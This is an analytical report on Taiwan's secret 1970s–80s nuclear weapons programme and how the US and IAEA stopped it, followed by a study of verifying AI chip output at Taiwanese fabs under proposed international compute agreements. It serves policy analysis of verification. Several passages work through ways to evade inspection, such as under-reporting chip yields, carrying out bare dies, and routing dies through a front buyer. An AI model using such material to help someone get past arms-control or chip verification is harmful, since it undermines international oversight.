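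Secrecy made the agreement harder to carry out. Washington told Chiang that his government had to make sure every scientist knew about the nuclear agreements and obeyed them. But the terms were secret, and most of INER's staff did not know why their reactor had stopped. Some researchers may have broken rules that nobody had explained to them. This is the most charitable explanation, and it fits Vance's view of the laser work, but it fits the wider record less well, because the institute found that Taiwan pursued weapons for two decades under the cover of civilian research.

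The Americans also never carried out their main threat, as far as the released cables show. Each time they found suspicious work, Taipei had to stop it and make a stronger promise, but kept its access to American reactors and fuel. Someone in Taiwan who wanted a weapons option could try again in secret and face few consequences until the Americans noticed.

The pressure also did not make Taiwan safer. Chiang knew in 1978 that Carter was negotiating to recognise Beijing, which would end the defence treaty but leave Taiwan dependent on American goodwill and arms sales. That prospect made it harder for him to refuse Vance in the short term, but it also strengthened the case for a weapon that did not depend on the United States.

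Carter announced the change on 15 December 1978. Only hours earlier, Vance and Brzezinski had instructed Unger, in *Backchannel Message*, to see Chiang urgently and in strict confidence. Two days after the announcement, Taiwan's premier announced a larger defence budget and a faster programme for developing major weapons, according to Time's *Its mood as the shock wears off*.

The Nautilus Institute's *1978 CINCPAC China Assessment*, based on American Pacific Command records, describes little change in the Chinese threat to Taiwan during 1978, although China carried out three nuclear tests. The loss of American protection was therefore probably Taipei's larger new worry.

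On 10 January 1979, the American embassy reported that some Taiwanese officials wanted to leave their nuclear options ambiguous. At a recent defence symposium, a senior official had argued for developing nuclear weapons and said "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others there strongly opposed him. But Taiwan still had the reactor, the used fuel and the scientists it would need if the government adopted his view.

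## Closing the second programme and confirming that it ended

The TRR kept making plutonium while officials argued about who would pay to remove its used fuel. In a State Department memo of 13 March, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, Negroponte (1986) put the stock at about 2,000 used rods, with 180 more leaving the reactor each year. A year in the core would produce at most 73 grams of plutonium per rod, so the 2,000 rods could have held up to 146 kilograms, or 18 significant quantities.

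Negroponte considered the safeguards adequate and noted that the reactor now had an acceptable research programme with American participation. Taipei had agreed in June 1982 to let all the fuel go to the United States. But the two sides had settled the costs only for rods of Canadian origin, about $20 million of a probable total of $100 million, and Negroponte thought talks on the rest could be difficult.

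By then, Taiwan's military had already told INER to prepare to make weapons.

### General Hau's order

In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the chief of the general staff, ordered INER to develop the ability to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The military believed Taiwan could not hold out against a Chinese attack for longer than that.

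Taiwan wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons quickly without keeping finished ones, to lower the risk of exposure (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, CNN, 2025). The plan could work even with a reactor under inspection, because the used fuel could stay in storage, where inspectors would find every rod, until the government decided to build a bomb. Inspectors would probably notice missing rods on their next visit, but by then the work might be well advanced.

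To meet Hau's deadline, INER needed to separate 8 kilograms of plutonium in three to six months. That is 44 to 89 grams a day, or roughly the amount in one fuel rod. The hot lab that Taiwan closed in 1977 would have separated less than one gram a day, even on the highest estimate. INER also needed time to turn the plutonium into metal and assemble the weapon, so the daily rate it needed must have been higher than 44 to 89 grams.

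Taiwan decided early on not to test a bomb, because the island was too small for an underground explosion and a test over or in the sea was politically impossible. INER relied instead on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives, including "cold" tests. In a plutonium bomb, explosives squeeze a metal core until a chain reaction starts. In a cold test, engineers squeeze a substitute core that cannot sustain a chain reaction and measure how it behaves. The substitute need not contain plutonium, and simulations use no nuclear material, so this work gave inspectors little or nothing to count.

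Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* describes a plan to carry a small nuclear bomb in the spare fuel tank of the Indigenous Defence Fighter, a jet that Taiwan developed itself. The jet would have a range of about 800 kilometres with the bomb on board. The pilot would be unmarried and would know only that he was unlikely to return. The United States had stopped Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon to China, but it had unintentionally helped with the fighter.

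The military seems to have thought less about when it would use such a weapon. The institute found no strong nuclear strategy, only an apparent belief that announcing a bomb would deter China.

### Hot cells or a plutonium plant

Accounts differ on what INER was building to separate the plutonium. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* describes a "multiple hot cell facility" that INER apparently began in 1987, but notes that little information is public. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan* also dates a facility that could separate plutonium to 1987. The summary of Albright and Stricker's 2018 book describes a bigger facility, a secret and "relatively large" separation plant, and includes a satellite image of the building.

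These accounts may all describe the same building, since a small reprocessing plant also needs shielded rooms and could look like a row of hot cells. The size still matters, because Taiwan could have defended a few laboratory cells as fuel research, but a plant that processed a rod a day would have been hard to explain because its power stations did not use plutonium.

The larger plant fits Hau's deadline better. The book also has better sources than the earlier accounts. According to its Barnes & Noble description, it draws on newly declassified American documents, Chinese-language sources and the testimony of Chang Hsien-yi, INER's former deputy director. But Chang had defected over this programme, and a larger plant makes his decision easier to justify.

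The 1971 agreement did not require either version to be on the IAEA's list while the building was empty, but both would have broken the promises Taipei made to Washington in the secret agreement of 1977.

### Chang Hsien-yi and the CIA

Chang was an army colonel who had worked on the weapons project since 1967. The military sent him to study in the United States, including at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He told CNN that the students in his group all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons work, although nobody had put it in writing. He returned to Taiwan in 1977 with a doctorate in nuclear engineering and led the work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions.

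His accounts of how he became an informant vary a little. He told CNN that he turned down a CIA caller's lunch invitation in 1969 or 1970, agreed to talk in 1980, passed a lie-detector test and became a regular informant in 1984. In the oral history that Lo and Chung describe, he dates the CIA's approach to 1982. The dates may refer to different stages of recruitment. In either account, he was working for the CIA before Hau gave his order.

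Every two or three months, Chang met a case officer he knew as "Mark", often near the Shilin night market in Taipei. He confirmed intelligence from other sources, reported what the programme was buying and what officials had said in meetings, and photographed documents. His information filled a gap that inspections had left since the 1970s, because INER always had a civilian explanation for its research. Albright told CNN that these cover stories were "unbelievably good" and that Chang gave Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny.

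Other American officials may not have known what he was reporting. The part of Negroponte's memo that censors released contains no hint of it.

### January 1988

President Chiang Ching-kuo was seriously ill by late 1987. His government had lifted martial law that July and was planning elections. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the Reagan administration feared that Hau would use Chiang's death to seize power and order weapons to be built. The institute says the decision to stop the programme was made in 1987 and the final phase of the dispute came in early 1988.

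Chang was also in growing danger. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, which draws on records the National Security Archive later released, explains that his information had become so specific that American officials thought Taiwanese intelligence could use it to identify him. A trial would have embarrassed both governments.

The CIA arranged for a US-registered company to give Chang a work visa and a new passport. He left on 9 January 1988, flying from Kaohsiung to Seattle through Hong Kong, while his wife travelled through Japan. Chiang died four days later, and Vice President Lee Teng-hui succeeded him.

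Washington pressed Lee almost at once. David Dean, who headed AIT's office in Taipei, brought him a memorandum, which Lee signed. This account comes from Hau's diary, published in 2000 and summarised in *Nuclear Weapons in Taiwan*. According to Thinking Taiwan, Lee also gave President Reagan written guarantees that Taiwan would shut the TRR for conversion to a light-water reactor and ship its remaining heavy water to the United States.

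Lee was in a weak position to refuse because he was new in office, needed American support, and did not yet control the military that ran the programme. He also had less reason than Chiang to defend it, since he had not made the promises it broke.

The change was sudden for the Americans who had been working with INER. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists the titles and dates of declassified State Department papers. One from 22 December 1987 concerns help with converting the TRR, and another from 7 January 1988, two days before Chang left, is a draft agreement on the next phase of fuel shipments. A paper from 21 March concerns IAEA safeguards for decommissioning the reactor.

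The public learned of the affair that month. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan's defence minister had disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest, and that newspapers in Taipei said he might have fled with blueprints. Ten days later the Los Angeles Times relayed a New York Times report that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and closed its largest civilian reactor, evidently the TRR. Taiwan's government had repeatedly denied planning to make nuclear weapons.

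Washington did not take the case to an international body. According to The Diplomat, the State Department wanted to spare Taiwan public embarrassment and a private confession. This probably made it easier for Lee to cooperate, but it also meant that Taiwan never had to fully account for what it had done.

### Taking the programme apart

The Taipei Times reports that the secret laboratory closed within days of Chang's arrival in the United States, and that Washington and the IAEA dismantled it together. Cheung reports that American specialists took the separation plant apart and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel.

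| Step | Date and quantity | How outsiders could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutting the TRR | By March 1988 | IAEA safeguards continued during decommissioning |
| Disabling the separation plant | 1988; 50 concrete trucks | American specialists were at the site |
| Removing the heavy water | State Department papers on the shipment run from 20 May to 20 June 1988 | The United States received it and could measure it |
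| Removing the used fuel | Over a few years; about 2,000 rods in March 1986, plus 180 a year | Both sides could count rods on departure and arrival |
| Moving INER from the military to the civilian Atomic Energy Council | 1988; a State Department paper on the council's reorganisation dates from 17 October | American officials could follow who controlled its staff and research |
| Visiting CSIST | State Department papers from 17 and 28 October 1988 | American officials could see the military's own laboratories |

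If the TRR had only been switched off, Taiwan could have restarted it, as it did in 1978. Removing the heavy water made a restart much harder, because the reactor could not run on natural uranium without it. The remaining risk was that Taiwan would make its own heavy water, and The Diplomat mentions that Taiwan had once hidden equipment to do so.

Concrete made the separation plant unusable and would have been slow and noisy to remove. The Institute for Science and International Security says that filling the plant took most of the island's daily concrete production, which is hard to believe. A concrete truck carries roughly 6 to 9 cubic metres, so 50 loads would total 300 to 450 cubic metres, far less than an industrial island of almost 20 million people would use in a day. Either the trucks made many trips or someone exaggerated the story.

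Removing the fuel took longest. The institute estimates that the basic steps took less than a year, or "a few years" if they include shipping out the vast bulk of the TRR's fuel rods. Until the rods left, their plutonium was still in Taiwan, and keeping it out of weapons depended on the IAEA's count and on Taiwan having no working reprocessing plant.

Closing the programme could not remove the scientists' knowledge. In his diary on 13 February, Hau suggested that "unofficial research" might be continuing, and wrote that it was natural for a few scientists not to give up their achievements. He asked, "do we have to kill these scientists before America will be put at ease?" The transfer of INER partly addressed this problem by separating the nuclear staff from the officers who had given them orders. Before the transfer, newspapers could describe Chang's employer simply as a nuclear research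 centre at CSIST.

The Diplomat reports that by late 1988 the United States no longer had significant concerns about Taiwan's programme. American officials still kept watching. Besides the October visits to CSIST, the National Archives lists a 28 September paper on reported French interest in supplying nuclear goods to Taiwan. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's removal of Chang forced Taiwan to move its research away from weapons.

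### The samples of 2004

Sixteen years later, the IAEA was still trying to establish what had happened. If the diplomats cited in the Associated Press' *Taiwan did plutonium testing* were right about the agency's samples, chemists in Taiwan were still separating plutonium in the mid-1980s, after the 1977 agreement had banned it. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council denied this, telling the Taipei Times that scientists had abandoned all plutonium experiments in the late 1970s. Only two gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling material) remained, and the council planned to destroy them soon.

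An American official also warned Arms Control Today that the experiments might date from the 1970s. Plutonium can be dated because one form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, with half of it decaying in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the separation took place. By 2004, about 62 per cent of the plutonium-241 from an experiment in 1984 would have decayed, compared with about 73 per cent from one in 1977. A laboratory could tell these dates apart in a clean sample, but a mixture of dust from both years would give a misleading date in between.

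Taiwanese officials were less certain in private than in public. The American Institute in Taiwan's confidential cable *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004) records their meeting with American counterparts in Seattle on 4 and 5 November 2004. David Yao, the council's planning director, said the IAEA had not finished evaluating Taiwan's nuclear history because INER could not give satisfactory answers about samples that suggested activity in the 1980s. Some of the people who knew the facts had died. The council was also questioning CSIST, which Yao described as very cooperative.

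Alex Burkart of the State Department offered records from his own files, which went back thirty years, to help Taiwan reconstruct its nuclear history. The American Institute in Taiwan was surprised and encouraged by Yao's openness, but saw no sign that an answer was near.

The discreet settlement of 1988 partly caused this difficulty. A full declaration then, while the staff were alive and the equipment was still in place, would have given the IAEA something to compare its samples with. In 1997, the Institute for Science and International Security called on Taiwan to reveal all its past weapons work. According to wire reports in the Southeast Missourian (2004), analysts said the government had never acknowledged a secret weapons programme.

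The IAEA now concludes that all nuclear material in Taiwan is in peaceful use, so it must later have satisfied itself about Taiwan's current activities. It could reach that conclusion without a complete history of the 1980s. The samples also do not suggest that Taiwan separated enough plutonium for a bomb, because an experiment with a few grams or less can leave detectable traces in dust.

### How much inspection contributed

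One view is that inspections failed in the 1980s, since Washington learned about the new separation facility from a spy, Chang, rather than from inspectors. The IAEA was inspecting the TRR throughout the period, and the United States had obtained wider access than the agency ever had. Even so, a senior American official called safeguards adequate in March 1986, after Hau had given his order. Albright and Stricker credit the IAEA with important discoveries at several points, but the best-documented ones date from the 1970s.

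In 1997, Albright's institute took a more favourable view of inspection, arguing that the constraints the IAEA and the United States had built up since the 1970s "proved essential" when Taiwan tried again. There is good evidence for this. After losing the hot lab, Taiwan had to secretly build a new plant to separate plutonium, buying the equipment piece by piece, mainly from European suppliers. It decided against a stockpile because it feared exposure. Thousands of used rods stayed in storage, and nobody has shown that any went missing. The plant was still unfinished when Chang left Taiwan.

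The institute's argument does not separate the IAEA's contribution from Washington's. Taiwan's leaders feared losing American protection, fuel and arms, which the IAEA could not threaten to withdraw. But American threats depended on somebody noticing a violation, and inspectors made it risky to divert reactor fuel. Taiwan also faced obstacles unrelated to inspection, such as having nowhere to test a bomb.

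The inspectors tracked fuel well but were poor at finding a plant that did not yet contain any. If INER had finished the plant, the inspectors might not have known until fuel rods went missing, perhaps only weeks or months before Taiwan had a weapon. Chang's information was valuable because it arrived before the plant had any fuel in it. His warning came in time partly because the earlier restrictions had left Taiwan without a plant for a decade. On this evidence, inspection slowed the programme but would probably not have stopped it.

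The argument that inspections delayed the programme still rests on a guess about what Taiwan would have done without inspectors. Taiwan might have moved slowly anyway, because Chiang had his own reasons to avoid a break with Washington. It is harder to believe that the military would have left up to 146 kilograms of plutonium in used fuel for years if nobody had been counting the rods.

### Traitor or patriot

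Taiwan's military listed Chang as a fugitive in 1988, and his arrest warrant expired in July 2000. He settled in Idaho and has never returned. Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University, told CNN that Chang is a traitor, arguing that nuclear weapons would have been a useful bargaining tool with Beijing. Lo Chih-cheng, a legislator from the Democratic Progressive Party, was less definite in 2017, saying that Chang had escaped Taiwan's courts but would have to answer to history.

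Some of the disagreement is about whether a bomb would have made Taiwan safer. The Diplomat suggests that it might have reduced the chance of war with China and secured the island's independence, while doing great damage to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Albright thinks it would have made a Chinese attack more likely and might have led Washington to reduce its military support. Su Tzu-yun of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research argues that precision missiles can now do much of what the military wanted small nuclear weapons to do against a landing force.

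Critics also object that Chang decided alone on behalf of millions of people. But those people had no say in the programme either, because an authoritarian government ran it in secret and denied that it existed. Albright and Stricker, who are not neutral because they relied on Chang's help for their book, want Taipei to reconsider its treatment of him and recognise his heroism.

Chang says he made his decision mainly because he feared war. He told CNN that he took seriously Deng Xiaoping's warning that China would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and that he regarded people on both sides of the strait as Chinese. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened his view that the programme had to stop. In 2017 he also spoke of "ambitious politicians", including military strongmen from any party, who might misuse the weapons. Washington had a similar fear about Hau, but Chang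 described his decades later, when he knew the outcome.

At 81, he still rejected the charge against him, telling CNN in 2025 that he had acted with a clear conscience and that there was no betrayal, "at least not to myself".

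## What inspectors would have to count at Taiwan's chip factories

IAEA inspectors in Taiwan could count used fuel rods, but they had nothing to count at an unfinished plant that held no fuel. Counting would work better at a chip factory, because chips are separate objects that inspectors could number and track. But there would be far more chips than there were rods. The Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) had used about 2,000 rods by 1986, while one fab can make hundreds of thousands of AI chips in a month.

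### What an agreement might need checked

An agreement that limits computing power would need a reliable count of the AI chips a fab has made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspections to check that a fab has made no more than a set number of chips, or only authorised designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) also proposes registering chipmakers' sales records, so inspectors would need to know who bought the chips.

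Some agreements might require special features in every chip, such as circuits that report its location or limit what its owner can do with it. Inspectors would then have to look inside the chips as well as count them.

The factory would also have to show that it made no undeclared chips. State Department scientists faced the same "difficulty of negative proofs" in Taiwan in 1973. A complete shutdown would be easier to check than limited production, because satellite images and electricity use could show whether a factory was running.

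### From wafer to server

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Over several months, machines build circuits on it in layers, printing the pattern of each layer with light in a process called lithography. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Each die is a processor, or part of one. The manufacturer tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and keeps the dies that work. The yield is the share of dies that work.

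A packaging plant turns a bare die into an AI chip by mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough for AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC also dominates this kind of packaging, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. After a final test, other companies build the chips into servers, often outside Taiwan.

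| Step | What inspectors could count | How a count could mislead them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers enter the fab | Blank wafers bought and used | The same fab may also make phone chips |
| Machines print the circuits | Wafers that pass through each lithography machine | The fab could have an undeclared machine |
| Engineers test the wafer | Working and rejected dies | The operator could report working dies as rejects |
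| Dies leave for packaging | Dies sent and dies received | Bare dies are small and easy to carry |
| The plant adds memory | Dies and memory stacks going in, chips coming out | A different plant could package diverted dies |
| Finished chips leave | Serial numbers, buyers and destinations | The buyer could be a front for someone else |

Inspectors could first learn how many usable dies the fab has made at the wafer test. Packaging offers the best cross-check, because the memory added at that step comes from other companies with their own sales records. The joint American and Taiwanese notices of fuel deliveries had a similar strength, because they did not depend on Taiwan alone.

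### What the main proposals specify

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave an early and detailed account of how inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to fabs. He considered three ways to make chips secretly:

- A declared fab could under-report its output. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines or their power supply, compare the fab's purchases of materials with its reported production, and check what leaves through the gates.
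- A declared fab could contain undeclared machines. Inspectors could search for them, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch for machine parts coming in.
- A government could build a secret fab. Other states could look for it by satellite, follow the sales of companies that supply fabs, and demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site.

Baker described this system to show that methods with a track record in arms control could produce a reliable count, not to recommend the system as policy. He relied on overlap between the methods, so that if a cheat evaded one, another would probably catch them.

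His gate checks, known as portal monitoring, come from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stood outside former missile factories and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. They did not need to enter the factories. The method would work less well at a fab, because an AI die is about the size of a large postage stamp and weighs less than two grams.

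To track chips after they leave the fab, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla*, proposed counting them on the production lines, then keeping the wafers and later the dies under secure custody at every step. A directory would list each finished chip under its owner's name. Custody matters because the later steps take place in more locations than fabrication does.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a rougher check that needs less access. Inspectors could estimate the most a fab could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That would expose an absurdly low declaration, but not a modest lie. For example, a fab that makes both phone and AI chips could switch some wafers from phone chips to AI chips and stay well within its maximum.

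In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. They estimate that fab inspections using cameras, staff interviews and stock audits could be ready in under a year. The estimate assumes that the major powers strongly want an agreement, so it excludes the time needed to persuade them. They favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden data centres, because a lost or stolen chip looks much like any other computer part.

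Checking that chips have required features is harder than counting them. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues say they know of no way to image a finished advanced chip without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. Inspectors could take some chips apart, but nobody knows how to prove that the rest are identical.

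Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors sample chips partway through production. This could help because later layers would not yet cover the circuits being checked, but it would also bring foreign experts close to the methods that keep TSMC ahead of its competitors. Harack and colleagues expect TSMC, chip designers such as Nvidia and their governments to resist any inspection that might reveal trade secrets. A plain count would reveal much less, so an agreement that required only a count would probably be easier to accept.

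*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete rules, in a draft treaty. An international technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared data centre. Monitoring would cover the memory as well as the processor and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's leading members could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

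The draft leaves monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written, so it specifies what inspectors must achieve at a fab but not how. Other proposals have similar gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that six included some tracking of chip production, but only three included fab inspections.

### Using TSMC's own records

Inspectors might be able to start from an existing register. The blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, argues that TSMC almost certainly has a list of every AI chip it has made. Under an industry standard, manufacturers can give each die an electronic identity number during the wafer test. The number usually records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it.

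The manufacturer writes the number by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon, and nobody can restore a blown fuse. A cheat could spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but could not change it to a number of their choice without rebuilding part of the circuit. An inspector could later read the number through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect the list by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, called a hash. This is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the whole list. If anyone later deleted or altered a single entry, the list would no longer match the published hash. TSMC could keep the list itself secret, since the hash reveals neither the numbers nor how many there are.

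Tampering is a realistic threat. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's newest production process. Someone with that kind of access might also be able to alter production records.

If INER had published a hash of its records in the 1980s, the IAEA could at least have checked in 2004 whether anyone had changed them since.

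The proposal has three weaknesses. nacicankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC keeps such a list, but has not seen it. A hash cannot show whether the list was accurate to begin with, so inspectors would still need to compare it with wafers, memory and machines. The list would also show only which chips TSMC made, not where they went.

### What a small error in yield could hide

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers of one AI chip each month, each wafer has room for 62 large dies, and 70 per cent of the dies work:

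10,000 wafers × 62 dies × 0.70 = 434,000 working dies a month

If the operator instead reports a yield of 69 per cent, the records show 427,800 working dies and leave out 6,200. Inspectors could not reject 69 per cent as implausible, because yields vary between wafers and improve as engineers refine the process.

The draft treaty measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each hidden die became a chip as powerful as an H100, one month's error would equal about 387 groups of 16. An average wafer in this example has 43 working dies, enough to exceed the limit.

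Sixteen chips are much less dangerous than a significant quantity of plutonium. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because that many H100s would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the amount of training their treaty would ban. At the same efficiency, 6,200 chips would need less than two days. An error of one percentage point therefore matters even if the limit of 16 is stricter than necessary.

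The operator would still have trouble hiding the dies from an inspector who asked to see the rejects. Each wafer has a fixed number of positions, so every die must be counted as either working or rejected. At a reported yield of 69 per cent there should be 192,200 rejects, but the factory would have only 186,000. If inspectors asked to see 100 reported rejects chosen at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one missing die.

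The operator could replace the missing dies with scrap from other wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to match rejects to their original positions on the wafer, or keep them under seal from the wafer test until they are destroyed. The draft treaty has a similar rule for finished chips, which count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Partly defective dies would complicate the count, because chip companies often switch off the faulty sections and sell the rest as a working product.

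Even so, dies are easier to account for than separated plutonium, because inspectors can count them individually instead of only weighing and sampling the material. A reported yield summarizes dies that the factory still has, or should have, so inspectors can check it against the rejects. If they accept the percentage without that check, the factory could hide working dies by reporting them as rejects.

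Inspectors could also check the supply of memory. An H100 uses five stacks, so 6,200 hidden chips would need 31,000. The operator would have to get them from one of three companies without leaving a record, or find a supplier outside the agreement.

Guards at the gate would probably be the weakest check. At standard wafer thickness, 6,200 bare dies of about 800 square millimetres each would weigh roughly 9 kilograms, so one person could carry them out in a bag. Working chips are bulkier and need memory and packaging, which inspectors could monitor elsewhere.

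### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC has already made large numbers of AI dies for Huawei, a Chinese technology company that American export rules bar from buying them. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC die inside, as Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions* reports.

The die reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo was not on the American restricted list when it placed the order. Sophgo denied having done any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

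Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million, from roughly $500 million worth of wafers bought through Sophgo, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. Neither figure comes from published TSMC records.

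Even the lower estimate of 2 million dies would have needed at least 25,000 wafers, or two and a half months of production at the fab in the example above. This assumes about 80 dies per wafer, because each die in Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, is about 665 square millimetres, according to the research group Epoch AI. The 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could have built up to a million of them.

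This could have happened even if TSMC had correctly reported every wafer and die, with Sophgo as the customer. An inspector at the factory would then have found no discrepancy. Outsiders discovered the problem by opening a finished product after the dies had reached China.

The case also weakens the idea that packaging is a reliable barrier. Huawei evidently had the dies packaged outside TSMC, since it received them as separate parts and built them into its own processors. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several 910C processors, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Inspectors who relied on memory sales to detect hidden chips would need to know where the memory ended up, as well as how much each company sold.

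To catch a false buyer, inspectors would have to follow the dies to where they are used. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer, and tracking until installation. Under the trilateral agreement, fuel leaving Taiwan for the United States stays on Taiwan's list until it arrives. If the same rule had applied to Sophgo's order, TSMC would have had an open entry for every die that had not reached a declared data centre.

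Finished chips also go missing after an honest sale. According to nacicankaya, US authorities shut down a network in December 2025 that had used false shipping papers and shell companies to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. At the price Scher and colleagues give for an H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, close to the monthly error in the yield example. A perfect count in Taiwan would help investigators identify the missing chips but would not stop the smuggling.

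### How chips compare with plutonium

| | Plutonium | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Any ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes some; a small secret plant can separate it | Fewer than 20 advanced fabs |
| Threshold | 8 kilograms, for a possible explosive | More than 16 H100-equivalents, for monitoring under the draft treaty |
| Signs that reveal it | Radiation, gas from reprocessing, traces in dust | None in storage; heat and electricity demand in use |
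| Numbering | Possible for fuel rods, not for separated plutonium | Possible for every die |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | A few years |

The greatest advantage of chips for inspectors is that nobody can make advanced ones in secret. INER, by contrast, started a separation plant on a site that inspectors already visited. A fab for AI chips is a huge building full of specialised machines from a handful of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab infeasible today and expect it to remain so in the coming years. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

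Secret production would also take a lot of money and skilled staff, which other governments might notice. Harack and colleagues point out that a country has limited amounts of both, so what it uses for declared fabs is not available for hidden ones. They still warn that a register of known chips would be misleading if someone was making chips that weren't on it.

A more immediate gap is that inspectors in Taiwan would not count chips made elsewhere, so even a correct count there would not give the world total. China has its own growing chip industry, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 to depend much less on TSMC's dies than the 910C did.

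A chip missed at the factory would be much harder to find later than missing plutonium. Chips leave no trace comparable to plutonium dust in a room where they were kept. Chips in a warehouse emit nothing, and even running ones can be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment, but that 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive sign outside.

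Inspectors would also start counting after millions of chips had already been made. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could identify most of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. A new count at the fabs would not find those chips, although they would matter less each year as they wore out or became obsolete.

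Progress in software works in the opposite direction. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly increase the capability of models trained with the same amount of computing. Developers still need many specialised chips, so a chip count would remain useful. But the number of chips that inspectors could safely overlook would shrink over time, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Scher and colleagues therefore let the technical body change the limit, and they mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit.

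## Who could inspect the chip factories, and on whose authority

When Taiwan lost its seat at the IAEA in 1971, the agency already had inspectors, a rulebook and agreements with Taipei. Chip inspections would start with none of these. As of December 2026, no international body appears to have a mandate to inspect fabs in Taiwan or anywhere else. Governments would have to bring Taiwan into a new agreement, and Beijing could object before inspections began.

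The negotiators of the 1971 trilateral agreement saved a lot of work by using existing IAEA rules. According to the definitions in the IAEA's published text, the agreement relied on a safeguards document that the agency's Board had approved in stages between 1965 and 1968, and on rules for inspectors that had applied since June 1961. Anyone drafting an agreement on chips would have to write equivalents of both.

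### Taiwan in the draft AI agreements

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council that other powerful states could join later. Its main text does not mention Taiwan, although the plan to track new chips depends on a few factories, most of which are in Taiwan.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join the agreement, some under threat of sanctions. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. Taiwan does not fit easily into either group. If only states could join, Taiwan would be left out, and members would be restricting equipment exports to the factories that make their own chips. If members treated Taiwan as part of China, Beijing would be responsible for factories it does not control.

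Harack and colleagues describe cooperative verification as taking place between two states, a "Prover" that tries to show it is complying and a "Verifier" that checks. That model does not fit a Taiwanese fab well. The United States might have to prove that its companies had not bought too many chips, and China would want to check, but the evidence would be in factories that neither country controls.

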